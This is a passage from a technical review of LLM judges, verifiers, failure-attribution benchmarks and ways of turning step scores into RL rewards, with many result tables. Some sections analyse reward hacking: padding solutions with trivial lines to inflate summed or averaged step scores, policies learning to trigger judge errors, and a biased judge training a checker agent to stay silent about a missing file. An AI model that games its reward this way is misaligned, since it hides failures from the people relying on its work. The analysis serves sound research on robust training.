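| Outcome scorer, 8B (Skywork-V2) | 53.8 | 39.7 |
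| Outcome scorer, 70B (INF-ORM) | 55.4 | 44.4 |
| Process scorer, 7B (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM) | 70.2 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-4B as an untrained judge | 72.4 | 51.9 |
| AgentV-RL, 4B, no tools | 77.4 | 55.1 |
| AgentV-RL, 4B, with Python | 79.0 | 57.4 |

The 25.2-point lead is over the 8B outcome scorer, and the 70B outcome scorer did slightly better than the 8B one. Both learned from preferences between responses, which prepared them poorly for finding errors in mathematics. The untrained judge is a more informative comparison, and AgentV-RL leads it by 6.6 points on MATH500. Only 1.6 of those points came from Python, so most of the improvement is due to the staged procedure and the training. On the easier GSM8K problems, the process scorer beat AgentV-RL, 95.4% to 93.3%.

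A full check by AgentV-RL used 8,349 tokens on average, compared with 2,560 for the untrained judge, and took 2.7 times as long. At that rate, AgentV-RL uses about 1.07 million tokens per problem to choose among 128 solutions. It would be fairer to compare it with an untrained judge that checks each solution three times and averages the results, since that would use about as many tokens.

The critiques also helped in a way that takes less compute. When the solver revised a single draft after one critique from AgentV-RL, its accuracy on MATH500 rose from about 43% to 84.2%, higher than the best choice among 128 drafts. Part of this gain may come from critiques that supply a missing step, since Qwen3-4B is probably better at math than the solver. With critiques from the untrained judge, the solver reached 80.0%.

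### Training on a score and a critique

Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, trained a judge and also used it to train a solver, which Zhang and colleagues did not do. Their judge, Agent-RRM, reads an agent's whole trajectory without a reference answer and returns its reasoning, a short critique and a score from 0 to 1. They trained Qwen3-8B on 28,000 judgements written by a larger model, then on 90,000 more examples with GRPO.

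The agent was also Qwen3-8B, with tools such as web search and Python. Fan and colleagues added the judge's score to a rule-based reward for the final answer:

reward = rule + 0.3 × score

If the rule gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a wrong answer can earn at most 0.3, so the judge cannot rank it above a right one. In another version, the agent made a first attempt, received the critique, and tried again, and training used both attempts. After training, the agent worked without critiques.

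The results below are percentages of correct answers on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), xbench (web research), Bamboogle (questions that combine several facts) and two mathematics sets:

| Agent | GAIA | xbench | Bamboogle | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.4 | 9.0 | 53.6 | 46.7 | 94.6 |
| Untrained, one revision after a critique | 25.2 | 15.0 | 61.6 | 56.7 | 94.9 |
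| Trained on rule | 34.0 | 32.0 | 61.6 | 50.0 | 94.5 |
| Trained on rule and score | 36.9 | 41.0 | 72.8 | 53.3 | 94.1 |
| Trained on rule, score and critiques | 43.7 | 43.0 | 76.8 | 60.0 | 95.1 |

Adding the score improved on the rule alone on 11 of the 12 benchmarks, and adding critiques as well improved results further on 10. Some of these gains are small. The rise from 53.3% to 60.0% on AIME 2024, for example, is two of the 30 problems.

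The evidence for the score is fairly well controlled, because the two runs differ only in the reward. The evidence for the critiques is weaker, because the version with critiques also had more training data, with two attempts per sample instead of one. That version also pooled first and second attempts in one GRPO group despite their different inputs, so a first attempt could get a negative advantage just because the revisions had critiques to work from. No run tested the judge's reasoning separately, so its contribution is unknown.

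Performance on AIME 2024 and xbench was best when the score's weight was between 0.2 and 0.4, and fell slightly at 0.5.

### Judges that choose their instruments

All the judges so far apply one procedure to every task. That suits mathematics, but a training run may mix mathematics with code, translation and conversation. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, use a language model, GPT-5 by default, to pick a scorer for each question. It starts with a library that contains one general scorer. If nothing in the library suits the question, it has two ways to add something:

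- It can search Hugging Face, a public repository of models, for a suitable reward model, download it, and write the code to run it.
- It can write a program, for instance one that extracts a numerical answer or runs code against tests.

Before adding a tool to its library, RLAR checks that a downloaded model's description matches its documentation, or that a newly written program runs. Neither check measures whether the tool's scores are correct. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading description could deceive the system.

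Llama-3.1-8B averaged 41.7 over nine benchmarks when trained with RLAR, against 39.9 when trained with GPT-5 directly judging every response. For Qwen3-8B, the averages were 47.2 and 45.9. The difference in compute was much larger. An 80-step run used about 120 million tokens and 288 GPU-hours with GPT-5 as the judge, but 23.7 million tokens and 72 GPU-hours with RLAR. Once RLAR has written a program, the program can score thousands of responses without another call to GPT-5.

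RLAR's largest reported gain is a 61.9% relative improvement for Qwen3-8B over the untrained model, from an average score of 29.1 to 47.2. The two main mathematics benchmarks account for 11.3 of the 18.0 points gained. The untrained model scored only 32.0% on GSM8K, although Fan and colleagues measured 94.6% for the same model. RLAR's test required a particular answer format, so much of the rise probably reflects learning the format rather than better mathematics.

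The choice of scorer seems to matter. In a separate test on 400 items from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, GPT-5.1 chose one of 50 existing models for each item. The models it chose were right 90.4% of the time, compared with 87.2% for the best single model and 78.4% for a random choice. Averaging the scores of all 50 models gave 51.5%.

*Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (Tan, Peng et al., 2025) applies a similar idea to questions about images and video. The policy marks the objects it mentions with coordinates, such as the position of each cup it counts. The scorer, Argos, reads the response and selects from a fixed set of functions. If the response contains coordinates, one model finds the named object in the image, another outlines it, and a program checks whether the point falls inside the outline. For the final answer, Argos can choose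 an exact text match, a numerical comparison with 5% tolerance, or a language model's verdict. A larger model also estimates how probable the answer is, given the reasoning.

Argos combines the results through a gate. With A for the accuracy of the answer, G for the share of correct points and Q for the quality of the reasoning, the reward in their experiments is

- A, if A is below 1
- (A + G + 0.1 × Q) / 2.1, otherwise

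A right answer with Q = 0.9 receives a reward of 0.995 if every point is correct and 0.52 if none is. A wrong answer receives 0 however well the policy located the objects, so errors in the detection models cannot give it a positive reward. However, the gate also means that when every response in a group is wrong, all the rewards are 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group, whereas Fan and colleagues' sum would still separate the responses. Tan and colleagues note that their reward is not a process reward, since Argos gives one number for the complete response.

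In a small ablation with about 1,500 training examples, the full reward beat a reward for the answer alone on seven of eight benchmarks, by 0.4 to 2.0 points. With G but without Q, four benchmarks were better, three were worse and one was unchanged. It is odd that a term with a weight of 0.1 should make the difference, and with gaps this small, some of the difference may be chance. The ablation tests the extra terms but not the selection, because no run applied every function to every response.

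### Whether a more accurate judge trains a better policy

An accurate judge is worth the extra compute only if the policy learns more from it. *CoSineVerifier* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from RLAR's, tested this for the simplest kind of judgement, comparing an answer with a reference. Even here, a rule may fail to match "2*2" with "4", and a language model may make mistakes when it converts units or compares large matrices. Miscalculation was the most common cause of error in the paper's sample, at 25%.

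CoSineVerifier is a 4-billion-parameter model that can call Python and a unit converter. Its developers first fine-tuned it on short examples of correct tool use, discarding the model's internal reasoning and any response over 200 tokens. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a correct verdict received a reward of 1, plus 0.5 if the model had used a tool, and a wrong verdict without a tool received a penalty of 0.5. The accuracy of verdicts that involved tools rose from 76.9% to 90.0% during this stage.

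On the hard part of VerifyBench, a benchmark of such comparisons, the model scored 91.9%, compared with 88.7% for OpenAI's o3 and 84.1% for the model it started from. It also wrote an average of 95 tokens per verdict, compared with 870 for the starting model, because it did calculations in Python instead of working through them at length in words. So using tools does not always increase the compute needed for judging.

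The team then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 42,000 competition problems, changing only the verifier. CoSineVerifier produced the best policy, with reported improvements of 1.7% to 6.6% on AIME 2024 and 1.8% to 6.0% on AIME 2025. The rule-based verifier did clearly worse than the model-based ones. These results support the link between a verifier's accuracy and the performance of the trained policy, but the smallest gains amount to about half a problem on a 30-problem test. The comparison is still valuable because, as *No Free Checker* (2026) notes in a survey of verifiers for robots, researchers rarely report both a verifier's agreement rate and the gain in the trained policy.

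*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training tolerates erroneous rewards. It examines whether a judge's agreement with a stronger judge predicts how well the policy turns out, using rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that a judge marks as met or unmet. It does not separate the effects of different kinds of error, but *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on imperfect verifiers, finds that the kind of error matters more than the rate. Two judges with the same accuracy could train very different policies, because random errors mostly slow training, while errors that the policy can learn to trigger, such as a judge accepting an empty answer, can stop or reverse progress.

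A judge's accuracy can also change during training, because the policy's outputs change. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier that worked without reference answers and whose false-positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model that wrote the answers became stronger. A benchmark score from before training would not have shown this increase.

*VeriCUA* (2026) measured its judge during the training of a policy that operates a computer through its graphical interface. The judge can probe the result before giving a verdict. Two runs differed only in whether the judge was trained or prompted. The trained judge wrongly rejected 4.6% of successes, against 10.0% for the prompted one. It also kept most of its lead in agreement with an executable check, which was 4.2 points in the first half of the run and 3.2 in the second. The trained judge attempted fewer probes, and only 3.2% of them failed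 to run, compared with 16.6% for the prompted judge.

How much computation a judge should use depends mainly on whether a reference answer exists. To score eight responses to one question, CoSineVerifier would write about 760 tokens and AgentV-RL about 67,000. When a reference is available, the short comparison is the better choice unless the reasoning itself needs checking. For plans, proofs and other work without a reference, a long check may be the only option. The 6.6-point improvement on MATH500 takes more than three times as many tokens, which can be reasonable for choosing one final answer. In reinforcement learning, however, the computation is repeated for every response at every update, and AgentV-RL's gains come from choosing and revising answers, not from training a solver.

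## How accurately judges find the agent and step at fault

A low score on one message in a failed attempt implies that the message helped cause the failure. Researchers test whether judges can identify such messages in a task called failure attribution, in which the judge reads the record of a failed trajectory and names the responsible agent and the earliest decisive mistake. Step rewards rely on the same ability, because a penalty is only useful if it falls on a message that contributed to the failure. The tasks differ somewhat, since a step scorer can mark down several messages and must also score successful attempts. But a judge that cannot find the mistake in a complete record probably cannot score the steps reliably either.

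Suppose a team of agents has to add up last year's sales from four regional files. At step 1, a planner asks for the files. At step 2, a collector passes on the files for north, south and east but omits west. At step 3, an analyst adds up the three files correctly. At step 4, a checker reports that the west file is missing, but approves the total instead of asking for the file. The error first becomes visible in the checker's report, but the collector caused it two steps earlier.

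### Who&When

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the task and built its first benchmark, Who&When. Let Z(τ) be 1 if trajectory τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the action of agent *i* at step *t* with a correct one, let the later steps adjust, and call the result τ′. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts. In the example, the team would have succeeded if the collector had sent all four files or if the checker had asked for the fourth, so the collector is at fault, at step 2. Three experts labeled the benchmark by judging from the logs what a correction would have changed.

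Who&When contains 184 logs from 127 systems. The 126 short logs have at most ten steps, where a step is one agent's turn, and come from teams that an algorithm assembled for each task. The 58 long logs have up to 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. The experts spent 84 hours labeling the logs. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled those by discussion.

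Zhang, Yin and colleagues showed the logs to a judge in three ways:

- All at once: the judge reads the full log and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the judge reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- Binary search: the judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains.

With GPT-4o as the judge and no access to the correct answer, the percentages of correct attributions were:

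| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| All at once | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Binary search | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |

On short logs, all three methods were worse than chance at finding the step. Giving the judge the correct answer raised the step-by-step method's accuracy to 25.5% on short logs but did not improve it on long ones. The paper's headline figures, 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, are averages over both kinds of log, with and without the answer. No single method achieved both figures, since the agent figure comes from the all-at-once method and the step figure from the step-by-step method.

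Reading the full log helps a judge identify the agent at fault because the evidence is spread over the whole attempt. A judge that reads step by step has to decide whether the collector is at fault before it reaches the checker's report. It may also stop at an early slip that a later agent repairs. Reading step by step helps a judge find the exact step because it assesses one message at a time, and language models often struggle to pick out one detail in a long text.

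Zhang, Yin and colleagues give this explanation, and another of their results fits it. On the long logs, the all-at-once judge came within five steps of the mistake in 43.1% of cases, compared with 33.6% for the step-by-step judge, although it was worse at naming the exact step. They also combined the methods by having the judge choose the agent from the full log and then check only that agent's steps one by one. This raised step accuracy on long logs from 7.9% to 12.3%, but used 1.7 times as many tokens as reading step by step. There were only 58 long logs, so that gain is two or three more correct answers.

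### What the judge needs to see

The logs in Who&When record what each agent wrote but not everything it read. In the example, a judge that cannot see the collector's instructions cannot tell whether the planner asked for only three files. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that such gaps prevent reliable attribution in at least 21% of the Who&When logs. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with the agents' full inputs and a description of each system.

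Their judge, apparently GPT-4o, could search this record. When given the correct answer, it identified the agent at fault in 65.9% of runs and the step in 30.3%. Without the answer, those figures fell to 59.1% and 26.1%. When the researchers kept the answer but removed the inputs and system descriptions, accuracy was 54% for the agent and 17% for the step. Rerunning the system from suspected steps improved step accuracy by three points.

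The advantage of reading step by step found in Who&When seems to depend on the logs and the judge. In TraceElephant, the all-at-once judge was better at identifying both the agent and the step, with 28.1% against 16.7% accuracy for the step. Chen and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step judge's input became too long in the later steps.

### Accuracy in 2026

Newer methods help the judge separate a mistake from its consequences. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the wrong final answer and traces back which messages supplied its information. In the example, the total leads back to the analyst's sum and from there to the collector's three files. A language model then reads these messages in order and marks where an error enters, spreads or gets corrected. A separate search looks for loops in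 which agents keep repeating an unsuccessful action. The two searches propose up to four candidates, and the judge considers whether repairing each one would have saved the run.

*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) selects the relevant steps with fixed rules instead of a language model. The rules follow handoffs between agents and distinctive numbers or names that recur across steps. The judge then reads the selected steps and a short overview of the whole run in a single call.

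In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues prompted recent commercial models without such preparation. The percentages they report correspond to test sets of only 63 short and 28 long logs.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested attribution on much longer records. Its 1,140 failed runs average 156 steps, where a step is one recorded event, and the decisive mistake typically comes 48 steps before the end. The paper's method retrieves suspicious steps and compares them with the instructions the agent had received.

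The best results from these papers are:

| Logs | Source | Judge model | Judge saw the correct answer | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 126 short | Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | No | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Who&When, 58 long | Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | No | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| Who&When, all 184 | Luo and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 69.6 | 46.2 |
| Who&When, all 184 | Luo and colleagues | GLM-5.3-Flash | Yes | 66.3 | 46.7 |
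| Who&When, 63 short | Zheng and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra | Not stated | 65.1 | 52.4 |
| Who&When, 28 long | Zheng and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | Not stated | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| LongRCA, all 1,140 | Zhang, Feng and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No | 51.1 | 24.1 |
| LongRCA, 200 selected | Zhang, Feng and colleagues | Kimi K3 | No | 61.5 | 31.5 |

On Who&When, judges now find the right agent about 70% of the time and the right step a little under half the time. Much of the progress comes from changing how the log and the question are presented. Liao and colleagues used GPT-4o, as the original study did, and raised step accuracy on the long logs from 8.8% to 32.8%. Luo and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 read each long log in a single pass, and it found the right step in 3.4% of them with the original prompt and 29.3% with a prompt that guided it through causal reasoning.

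Some of the improvement may come from a closer fit to this benchmark. Liao and colleagues' method includes rules for dividing responsibility, for instance between the agent that writes a plan and the one that carries it out. It also worked best with GPT-4o, while three newer open models reached only about 40% on the short logs. The researchers may have tuned the prompts to GPT-4o.

Results on LongRCA are less favourable. Always naming the agent most often at fault in each of its five data sources, without reading the log, would find the right agent in 40.3% of runs. The best method on the full benchmark beats this baseline by only 10.9 points. That method names the exact step in less than a quarter of runs and comes within five steps in 37.4%.

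Small models may hold information about the mistake that does not show up in their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise the decisive step. The probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations at the end of each step. For Qwen2.5-7B, it found the decisive step in 47.6% of the short test logs, while the best of three prompting methods found it in 14.3%. However, the probe was trained on labelled logs from the same benchmark, so it may partly have learned patterns in what the experts tended to blame.

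### Disagreement about the cause

All these percentages are based on one correct attribution per failure, but the sales example has at least two. Chen and colleagues blame the step at which failure becomes inevitable. If the checker's job was to catch missing files, the team could still have recovered until step 4, so under their rule the checker is at fault. Under the rules of Who&When and LongRCA, the collector is at fault. A judge could trace the failure correctly and still be marked wrong because it applied a different rule from the benchmark's.

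People also disagree when they follow the same rule. Among the LongRCA runs that more than one person labelled, pairs of annotators chose the same agent 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of pairs, the two chosen steps were more than 20 apart. If annotators erred independently and rarely picked the same wrong step, 40.3% agreement would mean each was right about 63% of the time. This rough estimate suggests that the judges' 24.1% should be compared with a figure well below 100%.

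In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) object to the search for a single cause. For their benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently reviewed 289 logs and marked every step they thought contributed to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Part of this disagreement comes from asking for every contributing step instead of a single cause, since an expert could mark several minor mistakes in one log.

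MP-Bench keeps the experts' disagreement over which steps are at fault and ranks steps by how many experts marked them. The researchers run the judge several times (three in the main tests), rank the steps by how many runs picked them, and compare the two rankings using normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). This measure credits each step in the judge's ranking with its share of expert votes. It divides that credit by log₂(position + 1), so the top places count most, then divides the total by the best possible total.

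Suppose that three experts mark the collector's step, two the checker's and one the planner's. If a judge ranks the checker first, the collector second and the planner third, then in the version with linear credit its score is

(0.67 / 1 + 1 / 1.58 + 0.33 / 2) / (1 / 1 + 0.67 / 1.58 + 0.33 / 2) ≈ 0.92

Exact matching on the top choice would give this judge zero. The ranking measure allows for the checker being a defensible answer, but the high score also shows how lenient the measure can be.

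When the scoring gives more weight to steps with broad agreement, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on the short logs and 0.44 on the long ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings. At 0.44, the model still ranked many clear failures badly, and the large gains on Who&When's single-cause labels show that the early methods were also weak. In and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that earlier reports of poor attribution stem from the single-cause assumption and not from the models' limitations.

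Judges can all name the same step and still be wrong if they share a tendency to pick the step where the failure becomes visible instead of the one that caused it. To label 1,496 failed runs, *ReCast* (2026) had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each name the step at fault. Their valid answers were unanimous in 766 runs, and two of the three agreed in another 346. The remaining 384 runs needed manual review.

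### What these errors would do to a reward

Luo and colleagues leave open whether their attributions help to repair a system. Using the attributions to train agents would go a step beyond repair, so what follows is inferred from the error rates.

Suppose a training program gives a reward of −1 to the one step the judge blames. Given Luo and colleagues' results for Claude Sonnet 5.5, about 46 of every 100 penalties would go to the labelled mistake, 23 to another message by the same agent, and 30 to a different agent. On LongRCA, about half would go to the wrong agent.

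A judge's errors would do limited harm if they were scattered at random. In a run of 156 steps, a judge that is right 24% of the time still picks the step with the true mistake far more often than it picks a typical other step. Totals over many runs can also be more reliable than individual attributions. On Who&When's long logs, each of the three original methods identified the web-browsing agent as at fault most often, as the experts did, although the methods had poor accuracy on single logs.

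However, judges' errors seem to follow a pattern. In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that judges often wrongly blamed agents that verify or retrieve information late in a run. The paper attributes this to earlier mistakes first becoming visible at that stage. The same agents were also among those most often actually at fault, so judges may simply name them too readily.

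This kind of bias could train the checker to stay silent. Suppose the judge blames the checker in 30% of failed runs when it reports the missing file, but in only 10% when it says nothing, and each blame carries a penalty of 1. If the report never changes the outcome, the average reward is −0.3 for reporting and −0.1 for silence, so training favours silence. More data would only make that preference more certain. If reporting makes a fraction *r* of these runs succeed, its average reward is −0.3 × (1 − r), which is higher than the reward for silence only when *r* is above two thirds. Adding a reward of 1 for a correct final answer would lower this threshold to about 15%.

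Dividing the penalty according to votes from several runs of the judge would not remove such a bias. Li and colleagues' coach scores every action, so it does not have to choose a single culprit, but it still has to recognise which actions did the harm.

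## Combining step scores into one reward

A step scorer returns a list of numbers, but GRPO in its basic form needs a single reward for each response. Suppose an agent solves a problem in four lines, which the scorer gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9. The simplest ways to combine these are to take the last score, the minimum, the mean, the sum or the product. Now suppose the agent pads its solution by replacing the first line with three trivial ones, such as a restatement of the question, that score 0.95 each.

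| Summary | Four lines | Padded | Encourages | Fails to reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last score | 0.9 | 0.9 | A convincing final line | Earlier work, unless the last score reflects it |
| Minimum | 0.3 | 0.3 | Repairing the weakest line | Improving any other line |
| Mean | 0.725 | 0.808 | Surrounding a hard line with easy ones | Removing one error from a long solution |
| Sum | 2.9 | 4.85 | Writing more lines | Brevity |
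| Product | 0.194 | 0.185 | Writing fewer lines | Extra checks |

The right way to combine step scores depends on what a score means. If each score estimates the chance of success, the last one already accounts for everything before it. A final score of 0.9 means the agent has probably recovered from whatever went wrong at an earlier step, so taking the minimum score would penalise it for a problem it has solved.

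When a scorer judges whether each line is correct, a high score on the last line is weak evidence that the proof is correct, because that line may follow validly from a false one. The minimum score is a better choice, since one wrong line can invalidate a proof and adding correct lines cannot raise the minimum.

If a scorer gives the probability that each line is correct given that all earlier lines are, the product of its scores is the probability that the solution contains no error. But the product falls as lines are added, so 20 sound lines at 0.95 give only 0.36. A single low score barely changes the mean, which is still 0.92 with one line at 0.3 among 20 at 0.95.

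### The sum and the minimum in training

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compared the sum and the minimum of step scores as training rewards. Each step had its own return, the reward that training attributes to it, including rewards that come later. Under the sum, a step's return is its own score plus all later scores. Under the minimum, the lowest-scoring step and every step before it get the lowest score as their return, and the steps after it get 0.

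Their scorer gives negative scores to steps that it considers wrong. Subtracting 0.5 from the scores in the example imitates this:

| | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Line 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Return, sum | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Return, minimum | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

Under the sum, the faulty third line has a positive return, because the good line after it outweighs it. (The training program still subtracts a baseline from all these figures.)

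When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the sum of its step scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. Training on the minimum step score reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from a reward for the final answer alone, and matched that reward's accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% as many updates. Using the minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. The experiment is strong evidence against using the sum, at least with this scorer, but it doesn't show whether the minimum is better than the mean, the product or the last score.

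### Scores and credit

Even a perfectly accurate score can be a poor reward for a step, because it measures the state of the work and not what the step changed. Suppose an agent's program fails its tests after the first turn, passes after the second, and still passes after the third, in which the agent only edited a comment. The scores are 0, 1 and 1. If these scores serve directly as rewards, the third turn gets the same reward as the second, even though the program was already passing before the third turn began.

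A step's credit is the part of the reward that the step is responsible for. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) defines it as the difference in expected reward between the action taken and an alternative from the same state, with the rest of the attempt proceeding under the same rules. Credit therefore depends on the alternative. Editing a comment in a program gets a lot of credit compared with deleting the program, but almost none compared with stopping.

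The easiest reference point to obtain is the previous score. If the chance of success was 0.5 before the first line of the four-line solution, the successive differences are +0.4, −0.1, −0.5 and +0.6. Xi and colleagues call this difference progress. It suits running estimates of success. With a scorer that checks each line separately, the last +0.6 would be misleading, because the error in the third line might still be there.

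### Potential-based shaping

Adding such differences to the outcome reward can change which policy is best, unless the additions take a particular form. Ng, Harada and Russell described that form in 1999. For a step that leads from state s to state s′, the extra reward is

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards, and Φ is the potential, a fixed function of the state. The best policy stays the same whatever function Φ is, provided that Φ has the same value, normally 0, in every state where an attempt can end.

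In the simplest case, γ = 1, the extra rewards sum to the final potential minus the initial one, because each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. The final potential is 0, and the initial potential is the same for every attempt at the problem. Shaping therefore shifts the total reward of every attempt by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

In the example, a correct answer earns 1, and the potential drops from 0.9 to 0 when the attempt ends. The rewards are +0.4, −0.1, −0.5, +0.6 and finally 1 − 0.9 = +0.1, for a total of 0.5. The padded solution earns +0.45, 0, 0, −0.15, −0.5, +0.6 and +0.1, which also total 0.5, so the trivial lines add nothing. If a developer leaves out the final drop to 0, each attempt keeps its last score as a bonus, and the policy can gain by ending in states that the scorer overrates.

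However, if GRPO uses only the total reward for each response, shaping adds the same constant to every total in the group and subtracting the group mean removes it, so training does not change. Shaping can help only when each step has its own return. The third line's return is then the sum of the step rewards from that line onwards, −0.5 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.2, which equals the final reward of 1 minus the estimate of 0.8 before the line. Because the attempt succeeded, the line gets a positive return even though it did harm. Over many attempts, the return averages out correctly, even if the scorer is wrong.

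A developer can instead reward the third line with only its difference, −0.5. This gives a much clearer signal from a single attempt, but the signal is only as accurate as the scorer, and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Comparing a turn with the best so far

Liao, Chen and Tang (2026), in *TCPO* (Turn-Level Credit Policy Optimization), use a different reference point. In their mathematics and code tasks, a step is a turn in which the agent writes a complete answer, and a rule-based check scores it before the agent revises it. The first part of a turn's credit compares its score with the best earlier one:

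credit = α₊ × gain + α₀ × kept − α₋ × loss

The gain is how much the turn beats the best earlier score. "Kept" is 1 if an earlier turn had already succeeded and this one preserves the best score, and 0 otherwise. The loss is any drop below the best score after a success. The three α's are fixed weights.

If 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9 are the scores of four turns and none counts as a success, the gains are 0.9, 0, 0 and 0. The agent earns nothing in the last turn for undoing its own damage, whereas the simple difference would give it +0.6. But this part of the credit doesn't penalise the damage either, and it can't recognise a turn that prepares a later success. Two further comparisons deal with turns that bring no gain before the first success:

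- Hindsight compares the best score that follows the turn with the average for similar turns in other attempts. If the best later score is 0.9 and the average is 0.6, the turn gets a credit of 0.3.
- For the turns whose wording was least probable under the policy, the program returns to the same situation, samples eight alternative answers, and subtracts their average score from the original's. It uses this result in place of hindsight if the scores differ.

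The second comparison is close to Zhang's definition of credit, except that it stops after one turn, so it can undervalue an answer that scores badly but contains the start of a good repair.

Liao, Chen and Tang added these parts one at a time while training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH-500 and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems:

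| Credit for a turn | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Same reward for the whole attempt | 56.6 | 27.9 |
| The turn's own score | 59.0 | 30.3 |
| Difference from the previous score | 59.8 | 30.4 |
| Comparison with the best so far | 62.2 | 31.5 |
| The same, with hindsight | 63.4 | 31.7 |
| The same, with hindsight and alternatives | 65.2 | 32.2 |

These figures are higher than single-attempt accuracy because a problem counts as solved if any of eight attempts reaches a correct answer at any turn. Replacing scores with differences gained only 0.8 points on MATH-500, or four problems. Each turn received only its own difference, which the program then rescaled and weighted towards early turns, so this result does not test potential-based shaping. The comparison with the best score so far helped more. Sampling alternatives increased training time by 3% to 5% and brought almost no benefit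 when the program chose the turns at random.

The "kept" term does reward an inherited state again. It is meant to discourage the agent from spoiling a correct answer, which matters because training attempts always run for the full number of turns, three in mathematics and five in code. If the agent could decide when to stop, the same bonus could encourage needless extra turns.

### Mixing process and outcome rewards

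Scores for the process can also supplement a reward for the final answer. There are three common ways to do this within a group of responses:

- A weighted sum adds a fraction of the process score to the outcome reward. Fan and colleagues' judge, with its weight of 0.3, works this way.
- A gate counts the process score only if the answer is right, for instance by multiplying the two, or in the form that Argos uses.
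- Separate normalisation turns each kind of reward into an advantage first and then adds the two advantages.

In this example, six of eight responses have the correct answer. A scorer gives five of the correct responses a process score of 1 and gives the sixth a score of 0.5. The two wrong responses get 0.5 and 0. In the last row, the process advantage compares only the correct responses with one another.

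| Method | Right, 1 | Right, 0.5 | Wrong, 0.5 | Wrong, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.54 | 0.54 | −1.62 | −1.62 |
| Weighted sum (0.3) | 0.58 | 0.31 | −1.47 | −1.74 |
| Gate (product) | 0.68 | −0.41 | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| Separate normalisation | 0.95 | −1.50 | −1.62 | −1.62 |

Only the weighted sum distinguishes between the wrong responses. It encourages partial progress on problems that the policy cannot yet solve, but it also rewards plausible reasoning that makes no progress toward the answer. Its weight ensures that right answers earn more than wrong ones only if the process score has an upper limit. If the process score were the sum of step scores, a wrong answer with the six padded lines would earn 0.3 × 4.85, or about 1.46, while a right answer in a single line scoring 0.9 would earn 1 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 1.27.

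The gate removes that risk. Separate normalisation also removes it in this example, but magnifies differences among the right answers. The sixth response, which reached the right answer with a minor omission, is discouraged almost as strongly as a wrong answer. This is useful if the response was a lucky guess, but harmful if its step score is wrong.

*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the gate and separate normalisation by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. The process score was a judge's rating of the whole solution (0, 0.5 or 1), so the experiment tests how process and outcome rewards are combined, not how individual steps are scored. On OlympiadBench (674 competition problems), accuracy with the outcome reward alone peaked at 46.3% and later fell to 43.0%. The gate reached 46.7%. Separate normalisation reached 49.6% when the process advantage covered all responses and 51.3%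 when it covered only correct ones. With the judge's rating alone, accuracy rose to 44.0% and then collapsed.

Tan, Yu and colleagues attribute part of the difference to groups in which every answer is right, where an outcome reward gives no signal. That can't explain why their method beats the gate, because in those groups the gate's product equals the process score, and GRPO's normalisation gives exactly the same advantages as their method. The two methods differ only in mixed groups, where separate normalisation gives the process score more influence, as in the table. Giving the process score a larger weight in a simpler formula might achieve some of the same gain.

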